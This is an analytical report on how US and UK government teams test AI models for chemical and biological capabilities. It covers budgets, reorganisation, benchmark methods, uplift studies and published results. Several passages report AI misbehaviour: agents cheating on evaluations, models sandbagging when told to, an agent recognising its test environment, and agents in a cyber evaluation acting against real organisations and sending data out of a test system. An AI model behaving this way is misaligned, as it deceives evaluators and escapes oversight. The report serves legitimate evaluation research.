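According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), CAISI had $11 million for fiscal year 2026. How the centre divided that among its six teams isn't public, but an equal share would be about $1.8 million. That would pay roughly nine people at AISI's top salary for technical staff and leave almost nothing for computing or contractors.

The administration asked Congress to raise the figure to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and listed testing for chemical and biological threats as one of the purposes. At the same time, it proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had added. The House's draft restored some of NIST's money but gave its laboratory programmes slightly less than the administration wanted. Gates and Szakal did not give the House's figure for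 CAISI.

The increase had apparently not arrived by November, when an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, or about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million) a year, which would fit the £360 million that The New York Times reported for AISI if that sum covers around six years.

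The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that one hired in April 2026 lost the job within days and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST named director in May. Since the resignation, the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. Other people have left too, but there is no published count of the departures, the centre's remaining staff or the Chem/Bio team.

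### The reorganisation

The centre's position began to change on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The three agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* described the order as one of the latest shifts by an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy. The order does not cover chemistry or biology, so CAISI kept its lead on unclassified chem-bio testing while other agencies took over the most prominent part of its cyber work.

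A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model-testing reports while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The newspaper linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

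There is a reasonable case for keeping some chem-bio results secret, because a malicious reader could use a ranking of models on a dangerous task to choose one. But leaving out such details would address that risk without stopping the reports altogether. The pause may not have been complete, because NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

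Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish "to the extent possible". In the letter, Budd cited competition with China and the needs of American researchers as reasons, and did not mention biology. Congress raised more questions in August.

On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The report did not name the three officials, so it is unclear whether any of them works on chemistry or biology.

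The change that followed seems less formal than a transfer. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CAISSI was still part of the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST was still its acting director. The November account supports the October report about whom the officials now answer to, but it doesn't establish that anyone has changed employer or that the Chem/Bio team has moved.

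A closer link to Kratsios could help the Chem/Bio team. The Action Plan gives his office the task of getting DNA manufacturers to share information about suspicious customers. If the team found that a model had become better at designing biological molecules, it could directly tell the people responsible for the next safeguard. However, Cairncross's job is cybersecurity, which is also the subject of the June order. A small biology team may struggle to get attention from managers whose most urgent problems are cyberattacks.

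### Should the centre get more money or closer supervision?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to fund NIST and CAISI in proportion to their responsibilities. Its paper *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, written after the Action Plan appeared, argued that the administration was relying on both bodies to carry out the plan while proposing to cut their budgets. The paper also recommended that CAISI lead tests of advanced biological AI tools, with help from TRAINS, because only a handful of these tools have any safeguards. The 2027 budget request would partly address the funding concern by more than doubling CAISI's budget, but it would still shrink NIST, the larger agency on which CAISI depends.

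The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has focused more on how CAISI should use its resources. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, its researcher Melissa Hopkins warned against running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm, as she thought the large companies were already doing. She wanted CAISI to start from the worst outcomes, above all pandemics, then identify which model capabilities could lead to them, and only then write tests for those capabilities. She also wanted agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology instead of generalists.

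This is sensible advice for a centre with $11 million, and it would give the Chem/Bio team a defensible reason to leave things out. However, a chemical weapon can kill many people without starting an epidemic, so a team that put pandemics first might do little chemistry. Hopkins was writing about biosecurity and did not have to weigh it against chemistry, but a team responsible for both subjects does.

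The administration's stated reason for the reorganisation is poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A White House official told The Information that these problems had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, Reuters reported. The June order makes this reason more plausible, because several departments now test models and someone has to stop them from duplicating or contradicting one another. Supporters also think the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

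Critics of the change fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a chem-bio result. But the concern is more serious in this field than in most, because evaluators keep the most sensitive questions and answers secret. If the centre said a new model posed little biological risk, outside scientists could not repeat the test and would have to trust the people who ran it.

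The hiring freeze may still matter more than the reporting line. CAISI could keep its independence, or get its $28 million, and still fall behind if it can't recruit biologists. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't want weak oversight, although a voluntary testing centre is also easier for a company to accept than a regulator.

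## How do the teams test a model's ability in biology and chemistry?

A team with few biologists has to choose which tests to spend the biologists' time on. Once specialists have written a set of questions, software can put them to every new model with little further help. A study in which volunteers follow a model's advice in a laboratory more directly tests what governments want to know, but someone has to recruit and supervise the volunteers, and the model may be out of date by the time the study ends. Between these extremes, evaluators can ask a model to write a complete laboratory protocol, interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, or carry out a task with search and software. Most of the public detail about these methods comes from AISI. In the US, NIST has drafted guidance on benchmarks and uplift studies.

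### Question sets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, with more than 280 questions each. AISI says they cover experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The questions are open-ended, so a model has to write its own answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it could get about a quarter right by guessing.

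AISI developed the questions itself and keeps them secret. Models learn from text on the internet, so a model may have seen published questions and answers and could score well partly from memory. Secrecy also keeps sensitive questions from people who might learn something from them, but outside scientists can't check a secret test. CAISSI has at least one public alternative, Scale AI's DualChem.

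For its expert baseline, AISI used people with PhDs in relevant topics or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, and they probably cover more specialities than any one person has mastered, so the low scores don't mean the experts were poor. A protein chemist, for example, may know little about interpreting the output of genome software. A language model is trained on text from all these fields, so it can score higher than the average expert on the whole set and still give a worse answer than the right specialist on a particular question.

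AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repetition averages out this variation, but it can't make up for a limited set of questions. If each answer were marked right or wrong, a score of 61% on 280 questions would estimate the model's score on similar questions in general with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

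The main weakness of a question set is that each question already contains a well-defined problem, whereas someone working in a laboratory has to recognise the problem first and then act on the answer. Question sets are therefore best for quickly identifying which models deserve closer study. A low score is some reassurance, provided the model wasn't refusing to answer or badly set up, while a high score is mainly a reason to run harder tests.

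### Working out a relative score

AISI publishes many of its results relative to the expert baseline. In 2025, the best biology result was +0.6, or 60% above the experts, which is easy to misread as 60 percentage points. The calculation is:

relative score = (model's score − expert score) ÷ expert score

AISI's figures make sense only as differences relative to the baseline, not as percentage points. In 2022, models scored −0.4 in biology, and subtracting 40 percentage points from the baseline of 38% would give a score below zero. AISI also reported a troubleshooting score almost 90% above a baseline of 44%, and adding 90 percentage points would give 134%.

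A model 60% above the biology baseline therefore scores about 61% (38% × 1.6). The −0.4 from 2022 corresponds to a score of about 23% (38% × 0.6).

The same relative score can represent very different performances, because the baseline changes from test to test:

| Test | Expert baseline | Score of a model 60% above experts | Highest possible relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | +163% |
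| Chemistry questions | 48% | 77% | +108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 70% | +127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | 61% | +163% |
| Image task with the highest baseline | 64% | impossible (102%) | +56% |

A model that scored 61% in both subjects would be 60% above the experts' score in biology but only 27% above it in chemistry. The difference comes entirely from the chemists scoring higher than the biologists, but someone who saw only the relative scores might conclude that the model was much weaker at chemistry. Relative scores are useful for tracking one test over time but poor for comparing subjects.

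### Checking the autograders

Ten runs of 280 questions produce 2,800 answers per subject, or 5,600 for both. If a scientist spent five minutes on each answer, marking one model's answers would take about 470 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. AISI uses autograders instead, including several for the troubleshooting questions.

An autograder can be wrong, so evaluators have to check it against people. Specialists usually mark a sample of answers without seeing the autograder's scores. Suppose chemists and an autograder both mark 200 answers about measuring vitamin C in orange juice, and they agree on 180 of them, or 90%. The effect of the other 20 on the model's score depends on which way the autograder was wrong. If it marked ten wrong answers as correct and ten correct answers as wrong, the errors cancel out and the average score is still right. If it marked 20 wrong answers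 as correct, the model's score is ten percentage points too high.

Evaluators also need to know whether an autograder favours a certain style. Language models tend to write longer answers than scientists do, so an autograder that rewarded length would exaggerate the models' lead over the experts, even if it ranked the models correctly against each other. Human markers are imperfect too, since two virologists may disagree about the same answer. If an autograder agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other, it is probably about as reliable as one could expect.

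In its trends report, AISI called validating autograders a significant focus of its work on methods. Its listed work includes a statistical framework for assessing an autograder's reliability while also answering the main research question. This should help a small team, which can look for a grader's biases in the data from an ordinary test instead of setting up a separate study each time.

### Writing a protocol

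In long-form tasks, AISI asks a model to write a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a biological procedure that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Two grading models then use a rubric to score the protocol from 1 to 10 on whether it would work. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component.

Because of the cut-off at five, a protocol that omits an essential step gets a low score however good the rest is. In one school method for measuring vitamin C, for example, pupils add iodine solution to the juice until starch in the mixture turns blue-black. A protocol that described the glassware, quantities and calculation perfectly but left out the starch would give the pupil no clear sign of when to stop. A teacher giving one mark per step might still award it nine out of ten, but it would score below five if the rubric counted starch as essential.

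This is a sensible way to score instructions, since a beginner can't easily supply a missing step, but it makes averages hard to interpret. If a model writes ten protocols, and five score 8 and five score 2, the average is 5. That is just high enough to count as feasible, yet half the protocols would fail. A specialist could throw away the bad ones, but a beginner might not know which they were. The share of protocols that score at least 5 is more informative than the average.

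A rubric reflects only an informed opinion about what will work. To validate the rubric's scores, AISI arranged wet-lab tests of selected protocols and reported that they were feasible. This is much stronger evidence than agreement between two grading models, which could make the same error about a technique.

If a team tries only high-scoring protocols in the laboratory, it can discover that the rubric was too generous, but it will never find a workable protocol that wrongly received a failing score. Wrongly failing a protocol may be the more serious mistake in a security test, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The result also depends on the skill of the person doing the laboratory work. An experienced scientist may correct a vague instruction without noticing, so a protocol that works for a professional may not work for a novice.

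### Photographs from the laboratory

A beginner with a good protocol can still get stuck. AISI's question sets include written troubleshooting questions about common problems with experiments, but these require someone to put the problem into words first, and a novice may not know which details matter. Models that can interpret images remove some of that difficulty.

AISI built image tests on top of its long-form tasks. The tests cover problems a novice would meet when following a protocol, such as identifying bacterial colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading test equipment. Each question combines an image with text written the way a novice might ask for help. AISI ran each task 20 times per model, twice its usual number, and compared the average score with experts' scores. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks, which AISI doesn't name.

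In the juice experiment, a pupil might send a picture of a very dark flask and ask what went wrong. A chemist would suspect too much iodine. A model that gives the same answer has interpreted the picture using knowledge of the method, which a written question can't test.

However, a test like this starts after the novice has noticed a problem and taken a usable picture of it. Real beginners may photograph the wrong thing, or carry on because the flask looks fine to them, so the test can overstate how much the model would help them. A test that allowed only one exchange would also understate how much a patient user could learn, because a real user can send another picture or answer the model's questions.

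### Agents with search and software

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps. AISI's published example, which takes place entirely on a computer, is designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. The model can search the web and use biological software. It has to find the right DNA sequences in online databases, put them together correctly and produce a text file in the right format.

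AISI has two versions of the retrieval step. In the easier one, it gives the model the database keys for the sequences, so the model only has to look them up. In the harder one, the model gets a general instruction and must work out which sequences it needs. A model that passes the first and fails the second can use a database but can't identify the right sequences. Testing the steps separately also helps locate failures later in the task, such as joining sequences in the wrong order.

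AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built another agent task, ReproBAIT, which measures whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and helps it divide up its work. In one cybersecurity experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised the same model's score by nearly ten percentage points. It later found that limits on computing power also affect results, because agents that can work for longer solve harder tasks. There is no obvious reason why biology would be different, so a biology agent that fails may have had a poor scaffold or too little time. AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

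Cheating can inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A biology agent with web access might find a finished plasmid file and submit it. That would not show whether it could design one, although a real user might not care where the file came from. Evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did to interpret a success, and in autumn 2026 AISI released a tool called Transect to make this easier.

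A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted during a test. Agents may be able to tell when they are being tested, though. In an experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside one of AISI's closed test environments worked out the institute's name. Sandbagging is a particular concern for chem-bio tests because a falsely low score could lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

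### AISI's new rules for agents

The AI Security Institute (AISI) changed how it runs agents after agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet, to match what a capable human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It discovered the problem through security monitoring on 28 July, when data started leaving a test system, and then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. One lesson it drew was that evaluators should have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

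*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations live, and reassessed the design of the tests and the environments they run in. After these changes, which it described as a first phase, AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

These commitments covered cyber evaluations, and it isn't clear whether AISI also applies them to biology agents. Question sets and protocol tasks should be largely unaffected, since a model can write an answer without going online. The plasmid task is more likely to be affected because it partly measures a model's ability to find sequences on the internet.

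If the limits do apply, AISI could allow access to a short list of scientific databases or give the agent a saved copy of them. A saved copy would give every model the same material, whereas websites change between tests. Either arrangement makes the task easier by telling the agent where to look, but also harder by removing the rest of the web, so AISI would have to be careful about comparing new scores with those from 2025. Live monitoring should affect scores less, unless staff stop a run before the agent has finished. It might even improve a biology test, since staff can notice cheating as it happens.

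### Studies with people

Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model, unlike the tests described so far, which measure what the model itself can do. In the most common design, researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without a model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better at the task or more determined to finish it.

AISI has used this approach for both writing and laboratory work. In one study, people without relevant expertise tried to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. In other internal studies, novices with access to a model attempted difficult wet-lab tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This last finding is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because keen participants may ask more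 questions and also work more carefully, so they might have done better anyway.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies about their work and its problems. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six were mainly about biology or biological risk. Twelve of the research teams included subject experts, but only half included social scientists. By comparison, AISI's decision to put behavioural scientists on its chem-bio team looks sensible.

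Some of the difficulties are old ones from medicine and economics that AI makes worse. The interviewees also suggested remedies:

| Difficulty | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | The developer updates it after half the volunteers have finished | Keep a fixed version of the model |
| The comparison group is hard to define | A search engine puts an AI-written answer above its results | Agree on common baselines and control groups |
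| Volunteers differ in their skill with AI | One asks detailed follow-up questions, another gives up after a single reply | Bring everyone to a similar level first |
| The groups influence each other | A volunteer with a model gives advice to one without | Plan for contact between groups and limit it |

Paskov and colleagues rate only the first of these as specific to language models. An online model may change during a study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Studying a fixed version of the model avoids this problem, but the developer may have replaced that version with a better one by the time the study ends.

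An evaluator can do everything in the table and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safer task that requires similar skills, and the result is only as relevant as that task. Volunteers may also differ from the people governments worry about. Most of the studies recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. A student paid for an afternoon may give up much sooner than someone who has a grievance and a year to work on it.

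Many of the studies were also small. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 11 of 55 people succeed without a model and 17 of 55 succeed with one, the success rate rises from 20% to 31%. That increase would matter a great deal if it were real, but chance could easily produce it in a study of this size. A small study that finds no clear uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

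### How to read an odds ratio

AISI reported the result of its protocol-writing study as an odds ratio of 4.7. An odds ratio is one group's odds of success divided by the other's, where odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The result therefore doesn't mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed.

The 4.7 in this example is AISI's figure, but the success rates are invented. If 20 out of 100 people succeed without a model, 80 fail, so the odds of success are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the group with a model. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the group's success rate, which is 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or about 54%. People with the model are therefore about 2.7 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

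The same odds ratio gives different results from other starting points:

| Success without a model | Success with a model, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |

An official who knew only the odds ratio couldn't tell whether most people with the model had succeeded or failed, so the two success rates are more useful for judging risk.

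AISI gave a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, the range of odds ratios reasonably consistent with its data. With the invented starting rate of 20%, that would mean a success rate between 41% and 66%. The whole interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A study with 55 people in each group and similar success rates would have had a wider interval, from about 2 to 11, so AISI probably had more participants or counted several results from each.

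This study measured whether people could write a feasible protocol but did not require them to carry it out. Only wet-lab studies, such as AISI's separate ones, can show whether the advantage extends to laboratory work.

### NIST's two drafts

NIST is trying to get the institutes, companies and contractors that test models to follow common practices. In January 2026, CAISI released a first public draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks for language models and agents, mainly for technical staff who test models. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March.

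The draft divides its recommended practices into three stages. Evaluators should first define what they want to find out and select benchmarks to match, then set up and run the test, and finally analyse and report the results. In the first stage, a chem-bio team might decide whether it is worried about novices or trained scientists, since a question that is useful for one group may be pointless for the other. In the third, it should ideally state the expert baseline alongside any relative score.

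NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and suggests that they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. CAISI fits that description because its budget is small. In January it said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The centre then published a first draft of its guidance on uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's new term for AI. The recommendations could still change, as comments are open until 22 February 2027.

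Shared standards would probably be more valuable for uplift studies than for benchmarks. A team that doubts a benchmark result can run the questions again, if it has them, but repeating an uplift study means recruiting new volunteers and paying for the laboratory again. Secrecy makes repetition harder. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons, and published studies often leave out important details of their methods. An agreed minimum of reported details, such as the model version, the resources available to the comparison group and the success rate in each group, would let readers judge a result without seeing the hazardous task.

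## What have the teams found about general-purpose models?

Most of what the UK and US teams have published about general-purpose models comes from four sets of results, three from 2024 and one from December 2025. Over the nineteen months these results span, models went from roughly matching specialists on written questions to beating them at several kinds of practical advice. The 2024 results are out of date because developers have since released much more capable models, but they are the baseline for the later figures.

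### Three tests from 2024

UK AISI published its first chem-bio results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a blog post about five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colours. Experts had written more than 600 questions on textbook biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and ways to automate or outsource biological work. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and contained a misconception that the model had to notice, while others used the jargon of a specialist in a narrow field.

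Most of the models did about as well as human experts, who had PhDs or relevant work experience and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. The Green model was slightly weaker than the experts, and the Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often. The Purple model was better than the experts at suggesting experimental approaches to advanced biology problems. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that didn't exist.

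The baseline came from few people. Two experts answered each textbook question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and eleven divided up some of the advanced biology. The autograder is another source of doubt. It almost never accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly right. AISI measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches two markers would reach by luck:

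kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.52 between the autograder and human graders, and 0.8 between human graders. If chance alone produced 40% agreement (a figure invented for illustration), those values would mean agreement on about 71% and 88% of answers. The finding that most models were near expert level probably still holds. Yellow's poor result is less certain because it depended on partial answers, which the autograder graded least reliably.

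Later that year, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024. The UK institute withheld its biology findings, so the only public ones come from the US institute, which ran five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. A month later the institutes did the same with OpenAI's o1, and the UK institute again published no biology results.

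| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with software | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker |
| Multi-step cloning, with software | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

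The human experts could use outside tools for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the US team gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. Claude scored well below the experts on the sequence questions without this software, but above them with it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An evaluator who tested only the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that Claude was worse than the experts at this task.

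The software had no clear effect on the cloning questions, but there were only 33 of them. If a model got about half right, its score would have a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, so a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed.

The US team ran two further experiments with o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the first, it asked the model each cloning question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts, which suggests that a user willing to repeat questions could get more from the model than its ordinary score implied. In the second, the team rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice sequence questions so that models had to supply their own answers. On four of the five types of question, o1 and most of the other models did worse, so the original format had probably inflated their scores. However, many of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as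 answering 380 when the correct answer was 379, and a marker testing whether the model understood the task might have accepted them.

Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests of o1, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both agencies were founding members of the TRAINS taskforce, which US AISI had announced four weeks before publishing the results. This is the clearest public case of other agencies contributing to an American chem-bio test, although the institutes don't say that the taskforce arranged their help.

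The teams published no chemistry results from either joint test. The US team also tested models only on ordinary research tasks, not on questions about weapons. So the public record for 2024 consists of one British test of security-relevant knowledge, with separate results for four subject areas, and two American tests of general laboratory biology.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's next major release came exactly a year after the o1 results, on 18 December 2025, the date on the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, the latest of them from October 2025, and again left the models unnamed. Its chem-bio findings cover much more of the path from a question to a working experiment:

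| Skill | Baseline | When models passed it | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Experts, 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above experts |
| Chemistry questions | Experts, 48% | No separate date | "Quickly catching up" with biology |
| Finding DNA sequences online | None given | No date | Can work from general instructions |
| Designing a plasmid from start to finish | None given | Not yet | Models struggle |
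| Writing a protocol | 5 out of 10, the minimum for a feasible one | Late 2024 | Consistently detailed and accurate |
| Written troubleshooting | Experts, 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
| Advice based on photographs | Experts, 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above experts |

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the average score of biology PhD holders as 40–50% in the text but 38% in the chart caption. This difference affects any conversion of the relative result back into a score. A model 60% above the experts would score about 61% with the 38% baseline and 80% with a baseline of 50%. The caption is probably the better guide, since it gives a separate figure for each subject, while the range in the text seems to be rounded to cover both.

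Plasmid design is the clearest case of models doing part of a job. The models could complete the harder version of the retrieval step, which gave only general instructions, but struggled to join the DNA sequences in the right order. AISI thinks this help might still cut the work from weeks to days. That seems plausible for a biologist who would notice and correct the wrong order, but a beginner might not realise the finished file was useless. AISI gives no expert score for the task and doesn't mention timing anyone on it.

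Models improved faster at writing protocols. They first produced feasible ones in late 2024, and by the end of 2025 they could write a protocol in seconds that would take a specialist several hours. AISI lists protocol writing among the tasks at which models now outperform PhD-level experts, though it doesn't give the experts' score. Its wet-lab checks of selected protocols support the finding.

Models had their largest lead over the experts in written troubleshooting. The best models scored about 83%, almost 90% above the biology baseline, so they gave good answers to most of the questions, while specialists did so for fewer than half. By late 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested could beat the specialists.

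This finding is hard to reconcile with the American results. AISI says a model first outperformed experts at troubleshooting in the middle of 2024, but at the end of that year the US team found both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 weaker than experts on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, which also test troubleshooting. The teams could both be right, because they used different questions and different experts. AISI also made its questions so hard that its own specialists failed most of them, which left models more room to score above the expert baseline. "Better than experts" therefore describes a model's result on a particular test, not its rank in general.

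Models overtook people at giving image-based advice only after overtaking them at the other skills. Until shortly before then, AISI had found the models' image-based advice far worse than what a beginner could learn from a PhD student in a suitable laboratory.

AISI also found that some models' safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to bypass, although its testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

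### What people did with the models

The results with human participants are the most direct evidence on uplift. In one study, AISI had people write protocols for viral recovery, the laboratory procedure for producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds ratio was 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) in favour of people with a frontier model.

Press coverage overstated this finding. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to succeed and that AISI had tested the capability in a wet lab. The first claim treats odds as probabilities. The second combines two separate pieces of work. The volunteers only wrote protocols, and AISI's laboratory checks tested selected protocols that AI had generated.

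AISI offers much less evidence about how novices perform in the lab. It says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". It doesn't say how many succeeded, or how many would have done so with a search engine instead. Without that comparison, the size of the uplift from AI is unknown.

Other details are missing too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chem-bio tests in the documents that developers publish about their models. They want readers to know what a test measures, how evaluators ran it and how the results affected decisions. The standard wasn't written for government institutes, but the same expectations seem reasonable for them. AISI does well on the first and gives partial information on the second. It leaves out:

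- the number of participants in the protocol study and in the laboratory studies
- the success rate in each group, and the model the participants used
- how many protocols went to the wet lab, and how many of those failed
- whether any result changed a decision about a model

The size of the protocol study can at least be estimated from its interval. Statisticians usually calculate such an interval on the logarithm of the odds ratio, where a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. Here the width is ln(7.9 ÷ 2.8), or about 1.04, which makes the standard error about 0.26. For a simple comparison, the square of that number equals the sum of four fractions:

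1/successes with AI + 1/failures with AI + 1/successes without AI + 1/failures without AI

With an odds ratio of 4.7 and two equal groups, each group would need at least about 130 people to bring the sum down to 0.07. That would be a large study for this field, since the median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants in total. But the estimate assumes that AISI counted each person once, so the study could have been much smaller if each person wrote several protocols.

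AISI says it withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is a good reason not to publish the questions or the marking scheme, but it doesn't explain the missing participant numbers, which are very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. The numbers are more likely missing because the document is a summary for a general audience. AISI says it plans regular editions of the Trends Report and aims to publish more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory.

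### What governments have published in 2026

Neither institute appears to have published a newer score for a general-purpose model's ability in weapons-relevant chemistry or biology. The closest result from 2026 is an American one about refusals.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several competitors a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting round its refusals often made its answers less detailed.

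CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it included, not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against a model as much as a useful one. CAISI doesn't publish the number of biology questions, though it says its equivalent cybersecurity set has 30.

Refusals also matter less than knowledge in an open-weight model because, as CAISI points out, anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. CAISI did not report a test of GLM-5.2's knowledge of weapons-relevant biology, but it did run general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This exam is a poor substitute for a test of weapons-relevant biology, but the Chinese model's closeness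 to the American ones in academic science is some reason to want that test.

Other official work that year covered different subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was about another Chinese model and, as the title indicates, focused on hacking. AISI's ReproBAIT study, published in October, covered specialised biological tools.

The teams may still be testing models without making the results public. In the ReproBAIT announcement, AISI says that its chem-bio team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments. In the US, officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports on models.

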